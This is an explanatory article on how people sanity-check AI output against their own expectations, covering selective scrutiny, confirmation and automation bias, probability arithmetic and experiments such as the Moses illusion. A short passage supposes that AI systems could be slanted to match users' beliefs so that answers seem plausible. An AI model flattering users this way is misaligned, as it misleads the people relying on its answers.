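# Checking AI output against one's own expectations

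## What a plausibility check is

A plausibility check, which most people know as a sanity check, is a quick judgement of whether a result could be right. The person checking compares the result with what they already expect, without tracing how it was produced. The check is meant to rule out obviously false results, and it will miss many other mistakes.

*Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, a psychology paper on how readers react to unlikely statements, quotes Connell and Keane's definition of plausibility as "the degree of fit between a given scenario and prior knowledge". Under this definition, a false scenario can still be plausible.

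People now apply the check to text, calculations and analyses from AI systems. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of how students treat AI suggestions on their writing, one student called a suggestion incorrect because "it contradicts established learning theory". This is a domain knowledge sanity check, in the study's terms. Another student looked for the theory the AI had cited and reported that it "cannot be verified". That is a different activity, because it involves searching for a source rather than relying on one's own memory. Comparing AI answers with other online resources is also different for this reason. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found this habit among US adults.

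### The three steps

The user has an expectation, compares the output with it, and then either accepts the output or looks closer.

Peng and Hicks (2023) formalize these steps for data analysis in *Modeling Data Analytic Iteration With Probabilistic Outcome Sets*. Before running a calculation, the analyst considers all the values it could return and picks out a smaller set, the expected outcomes, that they think will more likely than not contain the answer. The analyst's own probability for the expected set E therefore satisfies 0.5 < P(E) < 1. The remaining values form the anomaly set, which the analyst considers possible but unlikely.

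Peng and Hicks give the example of a data file that, according to the project scientist, holds 1,000 observations. The analyst loads the file and counts the rows. Any whole number from zero upwards is possible, but the expected set contains only 1,000, and the analyst might give it a probability of 0.99. A count of 999 or 1,001 would be an anomaly. The probability is the analyst's own, so the same output can surprise one person and not another. Peng and Hicks show from their definitions that an analyst with no expected set, who would accept any number, learns nothing from the comparison.

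What happens after a mismatch also depends on the person. Suppose an analyst expects a line fitted to the data to slope upwards, and it slopes downwards. Peng and Hicks describe an experienced analyst who knows that a few extreme values can reverse the slope and looks for them, and a novice who takes the result for ordinary variation and moves on. *Perspective on Data Science* (2021) lists three places to look: the process that generated the output, the process that generated the expectation, and the software. A mismatch shows that at least one of these is wrong or that the world has changed, and the user still has to find out which. The same article says data scientists should also ask how they arrived at a result they expected, though in practice people often skip this.

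### Deliberate and automatic checks

In the deliberate form of the check, the user estimates the answer before looking at the result. Auditors have turned this into a formal procedure. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* gives the example of a company's interest expense. The auditor uses the company's debt and the year's interest rates to estimate what it should have paid. With a debt of $40 million at 6%, that is $2.4 million. The auditor then compares the estimate with the amount in the company's books and investigates any significant difference.

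The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US listed companies, proposed in June 2024 to tighten the procedure. The proposal, summarised in PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, would bar auditors from building the expectation from the company's own figure or from information based on it. The board calls this circular auditing, because the auditor ends up comparing a number with itself. A user who reads an AI's answer before deciding what to expect runs a similar risk, since the answer may shape the expectation. The board has also seen auditors form expectations too imprecise to be useful.

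In the automatic form, a result seems wrong without the reader having made any estimate. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) offers an account of how this works. Understanding a statement already brings a few related beliefs to mind, and those beliefs also test whether the statement is credible, with little extra effort. For example, if you believe that Gil is a doctor and a friend tells you that he is 22, the two claims conflict, because you also know that medical training takes many years. The conflict prompts a closer and usually conscious assessment of whether the friend is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. Sperber and colleagues distinguish this from vigilance about the source, which concerns whether the speaker is honest and competent. They consider the automatic check imperfect but worth the effort. It is imperfect because it uses only the beliefs that happen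 to come to mind.

Experiments suggest that people run this test even when nobody asks them to. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, describe a task in which participants read a statement word by word and say whether the last word is spelled correctly. The truth of the statement has no bearing on the answer, yet people are slower to say "yes" after a false one. They ran the task with 84 readers, using claims on disputed topics such as biofuels. When claims agreed with a reader's beliefs, they found no significant difference in speed between true and false ones. False claims that went against those beliefs did slow readers down. For claims like these, the slowdown seems to depend more on conflict with belief than on falsehood.

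Much everyday checking falls between the two forms. *Principles for data analysis workflows* (2020) recommends "gut-checks", such as looking at the size of a table after merging two datasets, but acknowledges that in these checks researchers often just inspect the output by eye and decide whether they agree with it.

### Where expectations come from, and what goes unexamined

Some expectations are rules that hold for everybody. A share of a total cannot exceed 100%, a headcount cannot be negative, and the digits of any multiple of 9 add up to a multiple of 9. Even these rules miss some errors. If 9 × 47 is given as 432 instead of 423, the answer still passes the digit test. Expectations about orders of magnitude are looser but still widely shared, and most people would doubt a figure of 200,000 schoolchildren in a town of 50,000. Other expectations are personal and come from earlier results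 (last year's figure, the previous version of the report), from what colleagues have said, and from knowledge of the field. Peng and Hicks add familiarity with how the data arose and how the statistical tools behave, and for that reason they expect analysts to differ.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) notes that people without medical training who consult AI symptom checkers have few independent grounds for testing a diagnosis and are easier to sway. Expertise helps, but experts have gaps too. Analysts often work with data that a government or research institution collected, and *Inside Out* (2025) notes that unexpected results often turn out to stem from assumptions the analysts didn't know they were making. An expectation can rest on the same hidden assumptions.

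A plausibility check compares the result with what the user expected, wherever that expectation came from. A user who checks only for plausibility does not open the sources, follow the steps or read the code. A total that looks right can come from the wrong file, from code that drops some records, or from two mistakes that cancel out.

This matters more with AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding files, writing and running code, and drafting a summary. The user often sees only the finished work.

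### An invented example

Suppose a company's revenue was $10.0 million last year, and its manager expects growth of about 5% because growth has been close to that for several years. She asks an AI agent to calculate the actual figure from the sales records, and it reports 48%. The agent counted some rows twice when it combined two tables, which added $4.3 million of nonexistent sales to a true total of $10.5 million. The manager has never seen growth that high, so she opens the agent's working, finds the duplicates and corrects the figure to 5%.

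Another time she asks the same question about a sister company of the same size, and again expects about 5%. The agent reports 5.5%. It added up $10.55 million of sales without subtracting $340,000 of refunds, although last year's figure was net of refunds. True revenue is $10.21 million and true growth is 2.1%. The 5.5% looks about right to the manager, so she puts it in the board report.

She used the same check both times. She examined the 48% because it was 43 points from her expectation, and accepted the 5.5% because it was only half a point away. But the correct figure was 2.1%, which is 3.4 points lower than the one she accepted. If the agent had handled the refunds properly and reported 2.1%, she would have had more reason to question it, because it was 2.9 points from what she expected.

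The 48% is a gross error, a mistake that puts the output outside what a knowledgeable user thinks possible. The 5.5% is a plausible error, a mistake that leaves the output within the range the user expects. A plausible error can still be large, as 5.5% is more than two and a half times the real growth. The line between the two kinds depends on what the user knows. A manager who knew that a faulty product had pushed up refunds might have expected 1% to 3%, and then 5.5% would have stood out. Some errors belong to neither group. A reported 12% would be surprising but possible, and whether the manager looked into it might depend on how busy she was.

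Experts also miss errors that produce plausible results. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) describes a paper that Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, co-authored on how many votes Democratic candidates could gain by moving slightly to the right. Five years later, a student trying to replicate it discovered that Gelman had the sign of one variable wrong. Gelman told Nuzzo that coding errors often give ridiculous results, so you search until you find the fault, but these results "seemed perfectly reasonable".

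### Selective scrutiny and two biases

The manager's habit of closely examining only the outputs that surprise her, and accepting the rest, is selective scrutiny. Nuzzo calls it asymmetric attention and cites a 2004 study in which researchers observed scientists at three leading molecular-biology laboratories discussing 165 experiments. When results did not match expectations, the scientists blamed how they had run the experiment, rather than their theory, 88% of the time. Results that did match got little or no scrutiny. The scientists may often have been right to blame the experiment, but the matching results came from the same laboratories and could have had the same kinds of fault. Selective scrutiny still makes some sense, because time is short and, if the expectation is a good one, a surprising result is more likely to be wrong.

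Selective scrutiny is closely related to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or test evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists also use the term disconfirmation bias for harsher treatment of unwelcome conclusions, which *Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias* (2017) counts as a form of confirmation bias. None of this need be intentional. Drawing on a review by Raymond Nickerson, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues list conditions that strengthen the bias: a firm commitment to the belief, evidence ambiguous enough to read as support, a source that seems credible, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion. A manager who has already promised the board 5% meets at least two of these conditions before the agent starts work.

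Automation bias is the opposite of confirmation bias in that it favours the machine's output rather than the user's belief. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) defines it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated decisions and AI recommendations, so that the machine's output replaces the user's own checking or judgement. In the case of the invented companies, a manager completely influenced by one bias or the other would behave as follows.

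| Agent reports | True growth | Manager who favours her own belief | Manager who favours the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 5% | Rejects it, rightly | Accepts it, wrongly |
| 5.5% | 2.1% | Accepts it, wrongly | Accepts it, wrongly |
| 2.1% | 2.1% | Doubts it, wrongly | Accepts it, rightly |

When the agent reports 5.5%, both managers do the same thing, so an observer who sees only the final decision cannot tell which bias was at work. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues warn that in cases like this, agreement between user and AI can produce a false confirmation if both are wrong, as when a symptom checker reassures someone who should see a doctor.

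To separate the biases, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure of automation bias, from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, that counts the cases in which someone gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one. Which bias a person shows may depend on whether they trust the machine more than themselves. The paper cites work by Lee and Moray in which people who trusted automation more than their own judgement were more likely to go along with it.

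Several kinds of evidence bear on how well the check works. Probability theory can be used to work out what a match between output and expectation can show, given the share of wrong outputs that the check flags and the chance that user and machine make the same mistake. In laboratory experiments, psychologists have given people false statements and faulty calculators, or recorded their first judgement and then shown them AI advice that agreed or disagreed with it. Other researchers have watched people check finished AI work, or surveyed them about what prompts them to look harder. Further evidence comes from documented errors, only some of which fitted expectations, and from trials of ways to improve the check.

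## What a match with expectations proves

Like a medical screening test, a plausibility check can let wrong outputs through and flag correct ones for a closer look. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the user flags. How far to trust an accepted output depends on both rates and on the share of outputs that were wrong in the first place.

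### How many errors get through

Call the share of wrong outputs e, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. A share e(1 − h) of all outputs is wrong and passes the check, while a share (1 − e)(1 − f) is correct and passes. The share of accepted outputs that are still wrong is therefore

e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong, 40 with gross errors and 60 with plausible ones. The user notices 95% of the gross errors and 10% of the plausible ones, and flags 5% of the correct outputs. These numbers are hypothetical and illustrate the arithmetic.

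The user catches 44 errors, 38 gross and 6 plausible, and misses 56. Of the 900 correct outputs, the user flags 45 and accepts 855. The user therefore accepts 911 outputs in total, of which 56, or about 6.1%, are wrong. Without the check, 10% would have been wrong.

Now suppose a better AI gets only 30 of 1,000 outputs wrong, of which 3 are gross errors and 27 are plausible ones. The user is just as careful and knowledgeable as before.

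| Out of 1,000 outputs | 100 wrong (40 gross, 60 plausible) | 30 wrong (3 gross, 27 plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 44 | 5.6 |
| Errors missed | 56 | 24.4 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 45 | 48.5 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 49% | 10% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 6.1% | 2.6% |

With the better AI, the check lowers the error rate only from 3.0% to 2.6%. The user still catches each kind of error at the same rate, but the overall hit rate falls from 44% to 18.5% because nearly all the errors this AI makes are of the kind the user rarely notices. Nine in ten flags are now false alarms, and a user who keeps finding nothing may stop looking. This result depends heavily on assuming that the better AI makes mostly plausible errors, and only observation can settle whether newer models' errors are in fact harder to see.

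In both cases the check also changes the mix of errors. In the first batch, 60 of the 100 errors were plausible, as were 54 of the 56 that got through the check.

By the same formula, passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by (1 − h)/(1 − f). For gross errors in the example, this is 0.05/0.95, which cuts the odds to a nineteenth of what they were. For plausible errors it is 0.90/0.95, which cuts them by only about 5%. If the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, passing leaves the odds unchanged. If the hit rate is lower, an output that passes is more likely to be wrong than one nobody checked. This can happen when the expectation is wrong, as it was for the manager who accepted 5.5% growth.

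Psychologists often use signal detection theory to analyse decisions such as how readily to flag an AI's output. Hahn and Harris (2014) explain the theory in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, a review of research on human bias. The theory separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they demand before acting. A user who narrows the range of answers they will accept catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To do better on both, the user has to know more about the subject.

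The best threshold for rechecking an output depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. The user can estimate how many times more likely the output would be if the AI had gone wrong than if it had not. If a missed error and a needless recheck are equally bad, the user should recheck only when that ratio is above 9 for the first AI (900 correct to 100 wrong) and above about 32 for the second. If a missed error is 20 times as bad, the thresholds drop to 0.45 and 1.6. Accepting most outputs may therefore be sensible when errors are rare and do little harm, but when errors are serious, the user should recheck even some outputs that look fine.

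### When the user and the AI agree

A user who has worked out their own answer can learn more from comparing it with the AI's than one who only feels that the output is about right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the AI is right 90% of the time and the user 70%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. They therefore agree in 66% of cases, and the shared answer is right in 63/66 of those, so agreement raises confidence in the AI's answer from 90% to about 95%.

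Now suppose the user is still right 70% of the time overall, but is wrong in nine out of ten cases where the AI is wrong.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 69 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 9 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 21 |
| Only the user right | 7 | 1 |
| Chance the AI is right when they agree | 95% | 88% |
| Chance the AI is right when they disagree | 79% | 95% |

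Agreement now lowers confidence in the answer from 90% to about 88%. Disagreement raises it to 95%, because this user almost never notices the AI's errors, so a disagreement nearly always means that the user is wrong. A user who assumed independence would mistakenly become more confident after agreement and less confident after disagreement. In this example, agreement gives no information if the user is also wrong in 75% of the cases where the AI is wrong. Below that rate, agreement raises confidence.

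Independent agreement is much stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. If there are ten options and each party's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, two independent mistakes rarely coincide, and agreement raises confidence to above 99%. This is why two people who separately add up a long column and get the same total can be fairly sure of it. But the extra options do not help if the same cause leads both parties to the same wrong answer. If they make the same mistake in nine of ten cases where the AI is wrong, confidence is back to 88%.

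When an AI's output and a user's expectation contain the same error, the error often comes from a shared source. A language model learns from a very large collection of text, some of which the user has also read or heard about from teachers and colleagues. If a mistaken figure circulates widely enough, both may have picked it up. The shared source can also be a single document. A manager's expectation may come from last year's report, and an AI agent may open the same report to see how the company calculates revenue. If the report left out a subsidiary, the new figure and the expectation will both leave it out, so they will match well.

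The prompt can also create a shared error. Suppose the manager writes "confirm that growth was about 5%". An agent that calculates growth has to decide how to treat refunds, late invoices and exchange rates, and several choices may be defensible. If the 5% influences those choices, a match partly reflects the manager's own guess. Audit regulators object to circular auditing for the same reason. On the two-option question, suppose the prompt causes the AI to return the user's answer in three cases out of ten and the AI otherwise works independently. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. When the AI and the user agree, the answer is right about 85% of the time, but a user who thinks the AI worked independently would believe 95%.

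### Judging the AI by whether it agrees

People also use agreement to decide which sources to trust. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for how often two independent judges with accuracies a and b will agree on a two-option question:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

With the accuracies above, the user and the AI agree 66% of the time. A user who took that rate as the AI's accuracy would badly underrate the AI, because the user's own mistakes also lower the rate. Agreement can still help rank advisors if the user is right more often than not, since a more accurate independent advisor will agree with the user more often.

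The ranking fails when the AI and the user make the same errors. An AI that always gave the user's answer would be right only 70% of the time, but it would agree 100% of the time and so rank above the AI that is right 90% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that anyone who relies on agreement will overrate advisors who make the same mistakes as they do. They expect this to be common among people who work from the same incomplete information, and they tested it in experiments with virtual human advisors.

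Even so, it can be rational to think less of a source that contradicts you. The economics paper *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) starts from the idea that people who are unsure how good a source is should suspect it when it conflicts with what they have good reason to believe.

For example, suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 95% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. The user is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes. If the AI also answers yes, the chance that it is a good one rises from 50% to about 60%. If it answers no, the chance falls to 25%. Either way, the user has learned something about the AI without finding out the true answer. But if the AI answers no, the user should not only think less of the AI but also become less sure of their own belief, which should drop from 90% to about 72%.

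In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news firms have a reason to slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, because they want a reputation for quality and customers judge quality by whether reports fit what they already think. The slant can leave everybody worse off, including the firms, but it is smaller when customers receive independent evidence of what really happened. A company that sells AI systems to people who rate answers by plausibility could face a similar incentive, although Gentzkow and Shapiro study only news outlets. If it does, their result about independent evidence suggests that slanted answers are most likely on questions where users never learn the truth.

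Trained scientists also judge evidence by whether it fits their expectations. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. Both groups rated research reports as better when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs. In the laboratory experiment, the size of this effect depended on how strongly people held the belief. By the reasoning in the last example, a rational reader would show some such effect, so the finding alone does not prove that the scientists did anything wrong. The size of the effect and how the reader then uses the rating also matter.

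Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, describe a teacher who marks an unclear exam answer. The teacher can reasonably interpret the answer using what they know about the student, but it is a mistake to then treat the marks as further evidence that this student is better than another, because the marks already reflect the teacher's opinion. Users of AI can make the same mistake. If a manager accepts an AI's figure of 5.5% growth because growth is always about 5%, and the next year cites the 5.5% as another sign that growth is steady, the manager is counting their own expectation twice.

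Rabin and Schrag mention an experiment by the psychologists Darley and Gross in which seventy undergraduates learned about a nine-year-old girl's family and watched a video of her playing in either a prosperous or a poor neighbourhood. Some then estimated her reading level, averaging grade 4.29 for the prosperous version and 3.90 for the poor one. The others first watched a second video, identical for everyone, in which she answered questions with mixed success. Their averages were 4.67 and 3.71. The same ambiguous evidence had more than doubled the gap. The students who saw the prosperous and poor versions did not differ in their earlier opinions, so long-standing disagreements about how to read such evidence cannot explain the result.

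To see where this leads over time, the economists Rabin and Schrag model a person who starts out undecided between two hypotheses, A and B. The person receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ, which is more than one half. When a signal conflicts with the hypothesis they currently think more likely, there is a probability q that they misread it as agreeing, without noticing. They always read agreeing signals correctly.

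Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of signals point to the true hypothesis (θ = 0.7) and that a person misreads half of the signals that conflict with their belief (q = 0.5). If B is true but the person has come to believe A, 30% of the signals point to A and the person misreads another 35% as pointing to A. So 65% of the evidence seems to support the false belief, and the person will on average become more convinced of it. This happens whenever the person misreads more than about 29% of the conflicting signals, or about 44% if the signals are better (θ = 0.9). More evidence eventually corrects the mistake if the misreading rate is below this threshold, but Rabin and Schrag prove that above it the person has some chance of becoming nearly certain of the wrong hypothesis, however much evidence arrives.

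The order of the evidence also matters. If the person perceives three signals for A and then two for B, they will think A is 70% likely. An observer who knows about the misreading and the order would say 42%, because the second and third signals may really have pointed to B. If the two signals for B came first, the observer would say about 81%, because the person came to favor A despite first leaning toward B. By the same logic, a user who expected one answer, argued with the AI's different answer and then gave in has better grounds for confidence than one who liked the AI's answer from the start.

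Rabin and Schrag simplify by assuming that people misread evidence at the same rate however strongly they hold a belief, and never reinterpret old evidence. They expect similar results if people overlook conflicting signals instead of misreading them, as when a user dismisses a surprising output as a glitch. In their model, a person's best guess is still right most of the time, and the usual harm from the bias is overconfidence.

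### Rechecking only the unwelcome results

Even a user who judges each piece of evidence correctly can end up with a distorted picture if they look closely at only some of the evidence.

Suppose 100 analyses each estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Eighty get it right, 10 give 90 and 10 give 110, and the average is 100. The user hopes for a high number, so they recheck and correct every result below 100 but leave the results of 110 alone. The number of errors falls from 20 to 10, but the remaining errors are all too high, and the average rises to 101.

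Is the user better off? Hahn and Harris give a way to answer this. Statisticians often measure accuracy by the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the truth, and it has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth, and variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Rechecking raises the bias from 0 to 1 but lowers the variance from 20 to 9, so the mean squared error falls from 20 to 10. A person who uses one of these analyses should prefer the biased set.

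Prior expectations can improve a judgement even when they bias it, and statisticians often accept such trades. Hahn and Harris use the example of estimating what share of a population will catch a disease. The share in the sample is an unbiased estimate. A method that starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then adjusts to the data, is biased towards the middle but more accurate on average. If nobody in a sample of five is ill, the unbiased estimate is 0% and the biased one is about 14%.

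The answer changes when someone combines the analyses. Averaging tends to cancel random errors in opposite directions, but not errors in one direction. If every analysis independently had a 10% chance of each mistake, the average of 100 analyses would have a mean squared error of 0.2 without any rechecking and 1.09 with one-sided rechecking. In this example, one-sided rechecking helps anyone who averages fewer than 11 analyses and harms anyone who averages more. A manager who reads a single report benefits from it, while a company that adds up hundreds of reports for its annual plan may get a less accurate total.

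The user could also have avoided the bias with the same number of rechecks. Rechecking five of the low results and five of the high ones would have removed as many errors and kept the average at 100. Rechecking a random sample would also avoid the bias, but it would find fewer errors because most of the sample would be correct.

Hahn and Harris are sceptical of much research on bias. In their view, researchers who want to show a harmful bias must show that people are wrong on average, not just in one case, that this holds across a wide range of situations, and that it reduces accuracy. They argue that many studies show only that people treated a few pieces of evidence unequally. By the same standard, someone who selectively rechecks surprising AI output is not biased in this sense if the surprises fall evenly on both sides of the truth. The habit skews the results when the user's expectation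 is too high or too low, or when only results in one direction count as surprising.

Hahn and Harris also argue that choosing where to look is less dangerous than distorting what you find, because people who pick a source usually cannot know in advance what it will tell them. This defence does not cover the user in the example, who sees the result before deciding whether to recheck it, so the result determines how closely it is checked. They count selecting evidence by its content as a form of distorted judgement, which produces systematic errors much more reliably than choosing where to look.

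### Is it reasonable to look harder at what you don't believe?

The philosopher Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), defends the practice and then asks how it affects the resulting beliefs. He starts from a 1979 experiment in which the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Kelly says that people in such experiments usually examine the studies they dislike more carefully rather than ignoring them, and that many of the flaws they find are real.

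Kelly compares two ways in which Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, might reject Socrates' argument that humans have immortal souls. In one, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the other, he suspects a mistake for the same reason, looks harder and finds a word that Socrates used in two senses. Kelly accepts the second. Cebes's disbelief made him search, but his reason for rejecting the argument is the flaw, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortal souls. In the same way, a manager who doubts a report of 48% growth and finds duplicated rows has good grounds for rejecting it, but a manager who rejects a figure of 2.1% because it ought to be 5% does not.

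Kelly treats the amount of effort to spend on a piece of evidence as a practical question, which depends on what else the person could do with the time, such as catch a flight. He also points out that scientists spend far more effort on results the accepted theory cannot explain than on those it explains well. He doesn't think this makes them unreasonable, and he is reluctant to hold ordinary people to a stricter rule.

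The effort people put into questioning a result changes what they know about it. How strongly evidence supports a belief depends partly on which other explanations a person has thought of. Suppose an AI reports that sales rose after an advertising campaign. A manager who likes the campaign takes this as proof that it worked. A sceptical colleague thinks about it for longer and remembers that the campaign ran just before a public holiday, which could also explain the rise. Each may be judging fairly, but on different information. If this happens repeatedly, people will give welcome results more weight than unwelcome ones.

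Lord, Ross and Lepper went further than Kelly and thought it reasonable to give more credit to studies that agree with a well-founded belief. Kelly objects that what people believe would then depend on the order in which they got the evidence. If two equally reliable experts contradict each other, a person who discounts whatever conflicts with their current view will side with the one they happened to consult first. The calculation of an AI's quality given earlier avoids this problem as long as the user lowers confidence in both the AI and the belief, not just in the AI.

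Selective scrutiny also makes the order of the evidence matter, because an early belief affects which flaws and explanations a person goes on to find. Kelly accepts this, since the person really does end up with different evidence. But he thinks that people who know about this effect have to allow for it. He imagines someone whose only source of information about a man called Leopold is an acquaintance who passes on everything bad and holds back everything good. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold at first, but should revise their opinion on learning what the acquaintance is doing. People who look harder at unwelcome evidence are filtering their own information in a similar way. Once they realise this, Kelly argues, they should be less confident in the beliefs that the filtering has favoured.

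For the user with 100 analyses, that means treating the average of 101 as probably too high. They know the direction of the bias because they know which results they didn't check, but they can't tell how large it is without checking some of the results they liked.

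## Experiments with false statements and faulty calculators

Psychologists have measured in the laboratory which errors people notice, mostly using sentences that contradict common knowledge and calculators that return wrong answers. Few of these experiments involved AI, but the participants were in much the same position as someone who glances at an AI's answer and decides whether it is plausible.

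### False statements that readers reject quickly

In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept a statement at the moment they understand it, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. If so, a distracted reader would end up believing much of what they read. He and his colleagues had tested the idea with invented facts, for example about an imaginary animal called a glark, so their readers had no knowledge to check the statements against.

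Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the test with real facts. Thirty-six psychology students studied 96 short statements, and after each one the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Half the time a tone also sounded, and the students had to press a key to stop it. Some statements were about familiar matters ("soft soap is edible"), and others were about things few people were sure of ("toothpaste contains sulfur"). The students then answered yes-or-no questions about the statements under time pressure. For false statements on unfamiliar matters, the distraction cut correct answers from 55% to 45%. For those on familiar matters, it cut them from 83% to 79%. The second drop was not statistically significant, though with 36 people a small real effect could easily go undetected.

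In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues used only statements about familiar matters and left out the words "true" and "false". They told some students to remember whether each statement was true, and others just to remember the statements. Neither the instructions nor the distraction significantly affected how well the students later judged the statements. Readers seem to check familiar facts whether or not they mean to. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the instructions.

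The third experiment introduced the spelling task that Abendroth and Richter later used with disputed claims. When the last word was spelled correctly, the 32 students took an average of 893 milliseconds to say "yes" after a false statement and 744 after a true one. When it was misspelled, they took only 46 milliseconds longer to say "no" after a false statement than after a true one. Richter and colleagues had matched the true and false statements for how closely their words were associated, so odd word pairs do not explain the delay.

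These false statements were easy to spot. In a pilot test, people called them false 98% of the time and felt very sure. The experiments therefore show that readers react to gross errors on familiar matters in about a second, without trying. Readers have much less protection on subjects they know little about, and people often ask AI about those subjects.

### Errors that nearly fit

People also miss errors that contradict what they know well. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, people usually say two, although in the Bible Noah built the ark. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) review the research on this illusion, which the psychologists Erickson and Mattson began in 1981, in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, then asked them four flawed questions. On average, participants still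 gave the ordinary answer 52.3% of the time. The share fell to 26.5% when they had to judge statements, such as one that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, as true or false. When Nixon replaced Moses, the illusion disappeared.

Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, counts a response as an illusion of this kind only if the person demonstrably knows the right fact, which rules out ignorance. Her table of earlier experiments shows what makes the error easier to miss. In a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people missed 29% of wrong names that were closely related to the right one and 16% of less closely related ones. In a French-language experiment by Brédart and Modolo, people missed the wrong word 9% of the time when the sentence emphasised it and 34% when the emphasis fell elsewhere.

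Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. For a plane crash, between 26% and 46% noticed that survivors are alive, depending on the wording of the question, compared with between 73% and 93% for a bicycle crash. The question is equally absurd in both cases, but burial fits the idea of a plane crash much better.

One explanation is partial matching, which Speckmann and Unkelbach describe as comparing only some parts of a sentence with memory. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, so the sentence matches well enough that the reader misses the error. An AI answer that credits a famous finding to the wrong researcher in the right field would be a similar error.

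Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether participants notice the mistake and politely ignore it, or don't care enough to read closely. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them flawed, and included "can't say" as an option every time. The students still gave the ordinary answer to 49% of the flawed questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the flawed questions and 11% of the sound ones. Some students may have missed flaws because they didn't know the facts, since a separate group knew the key facts only about 70% of the time. In two later experiments, people could win or lose money on their answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly.

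Refreshing people's knowledge also did little to help them catch errors. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit that Büttner lists, participants who had just studied the relevant facts answered faster but still missed 31% of the errors, against 35% for those who had not. The task mattered more. Kamas, Reder and Ayers asked some participants only to look for flawed questions and others to answer the questions as well. The first group caught 62% and the second 40%, although Büttner thinks the difference came more from the first group's readiness to call questions flawed than from a better ability to detect flaws. Most people who read an AI's answer are trying to use it, like the second group.

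A hard-to-read font can also make readers more suspicious. In the experiments reported in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people who read the questions in such a font noticed more of the flawed ones but gave fewer correct answers to the sound ones. Signal detection theory predicts this tradeoff when someone becomes more suspicious without learning anything new.

Specialists do better in this kind of test. Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to look for errors in questions from both fields, because people have seen the facts of their own subject many times. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the study as evidence that expertise reduces the illusion.

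In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found that readers missed many of the errors in a set of questions and that this later harmed their memory. When Fazio and Marsh presented stories containing false facts more slowly, readers were no less prone to the errors.

The mismatch may affect people even when they don't act on it. In the *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) experiments, people felt less confident about flawed questions even when they had very little chance to think. Whether their confidence dropped depended largely on how closely the wrong word was related to the right one. A user might therefore feel slightly unsure of a wrong answer and accept it anyway.

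### When people want a particular answer

Participants in the Moses experiments had no stake in whether the ark belonged to Noah. People treat evidence differently when they favour one conclusion, as supporters and opponents of capital punishment did in a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), Lord and colleagues suggested that this happens because people tend to accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and to examine those that do not. By 1996 psychologists widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine information, and Edwards and Smith set out to explain how.

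Ditto and Lopez showed in 1992 that preferences also affect how soon people stop looking. Their participants evaluated a student and could turn over cards to learn more about him. According to the account in Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept looking for information that would let them say something nice, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards. A manager who hopes for good sales figures may likewise accept the first AI analysis that looks good, but ask for another run when the figures are bad.

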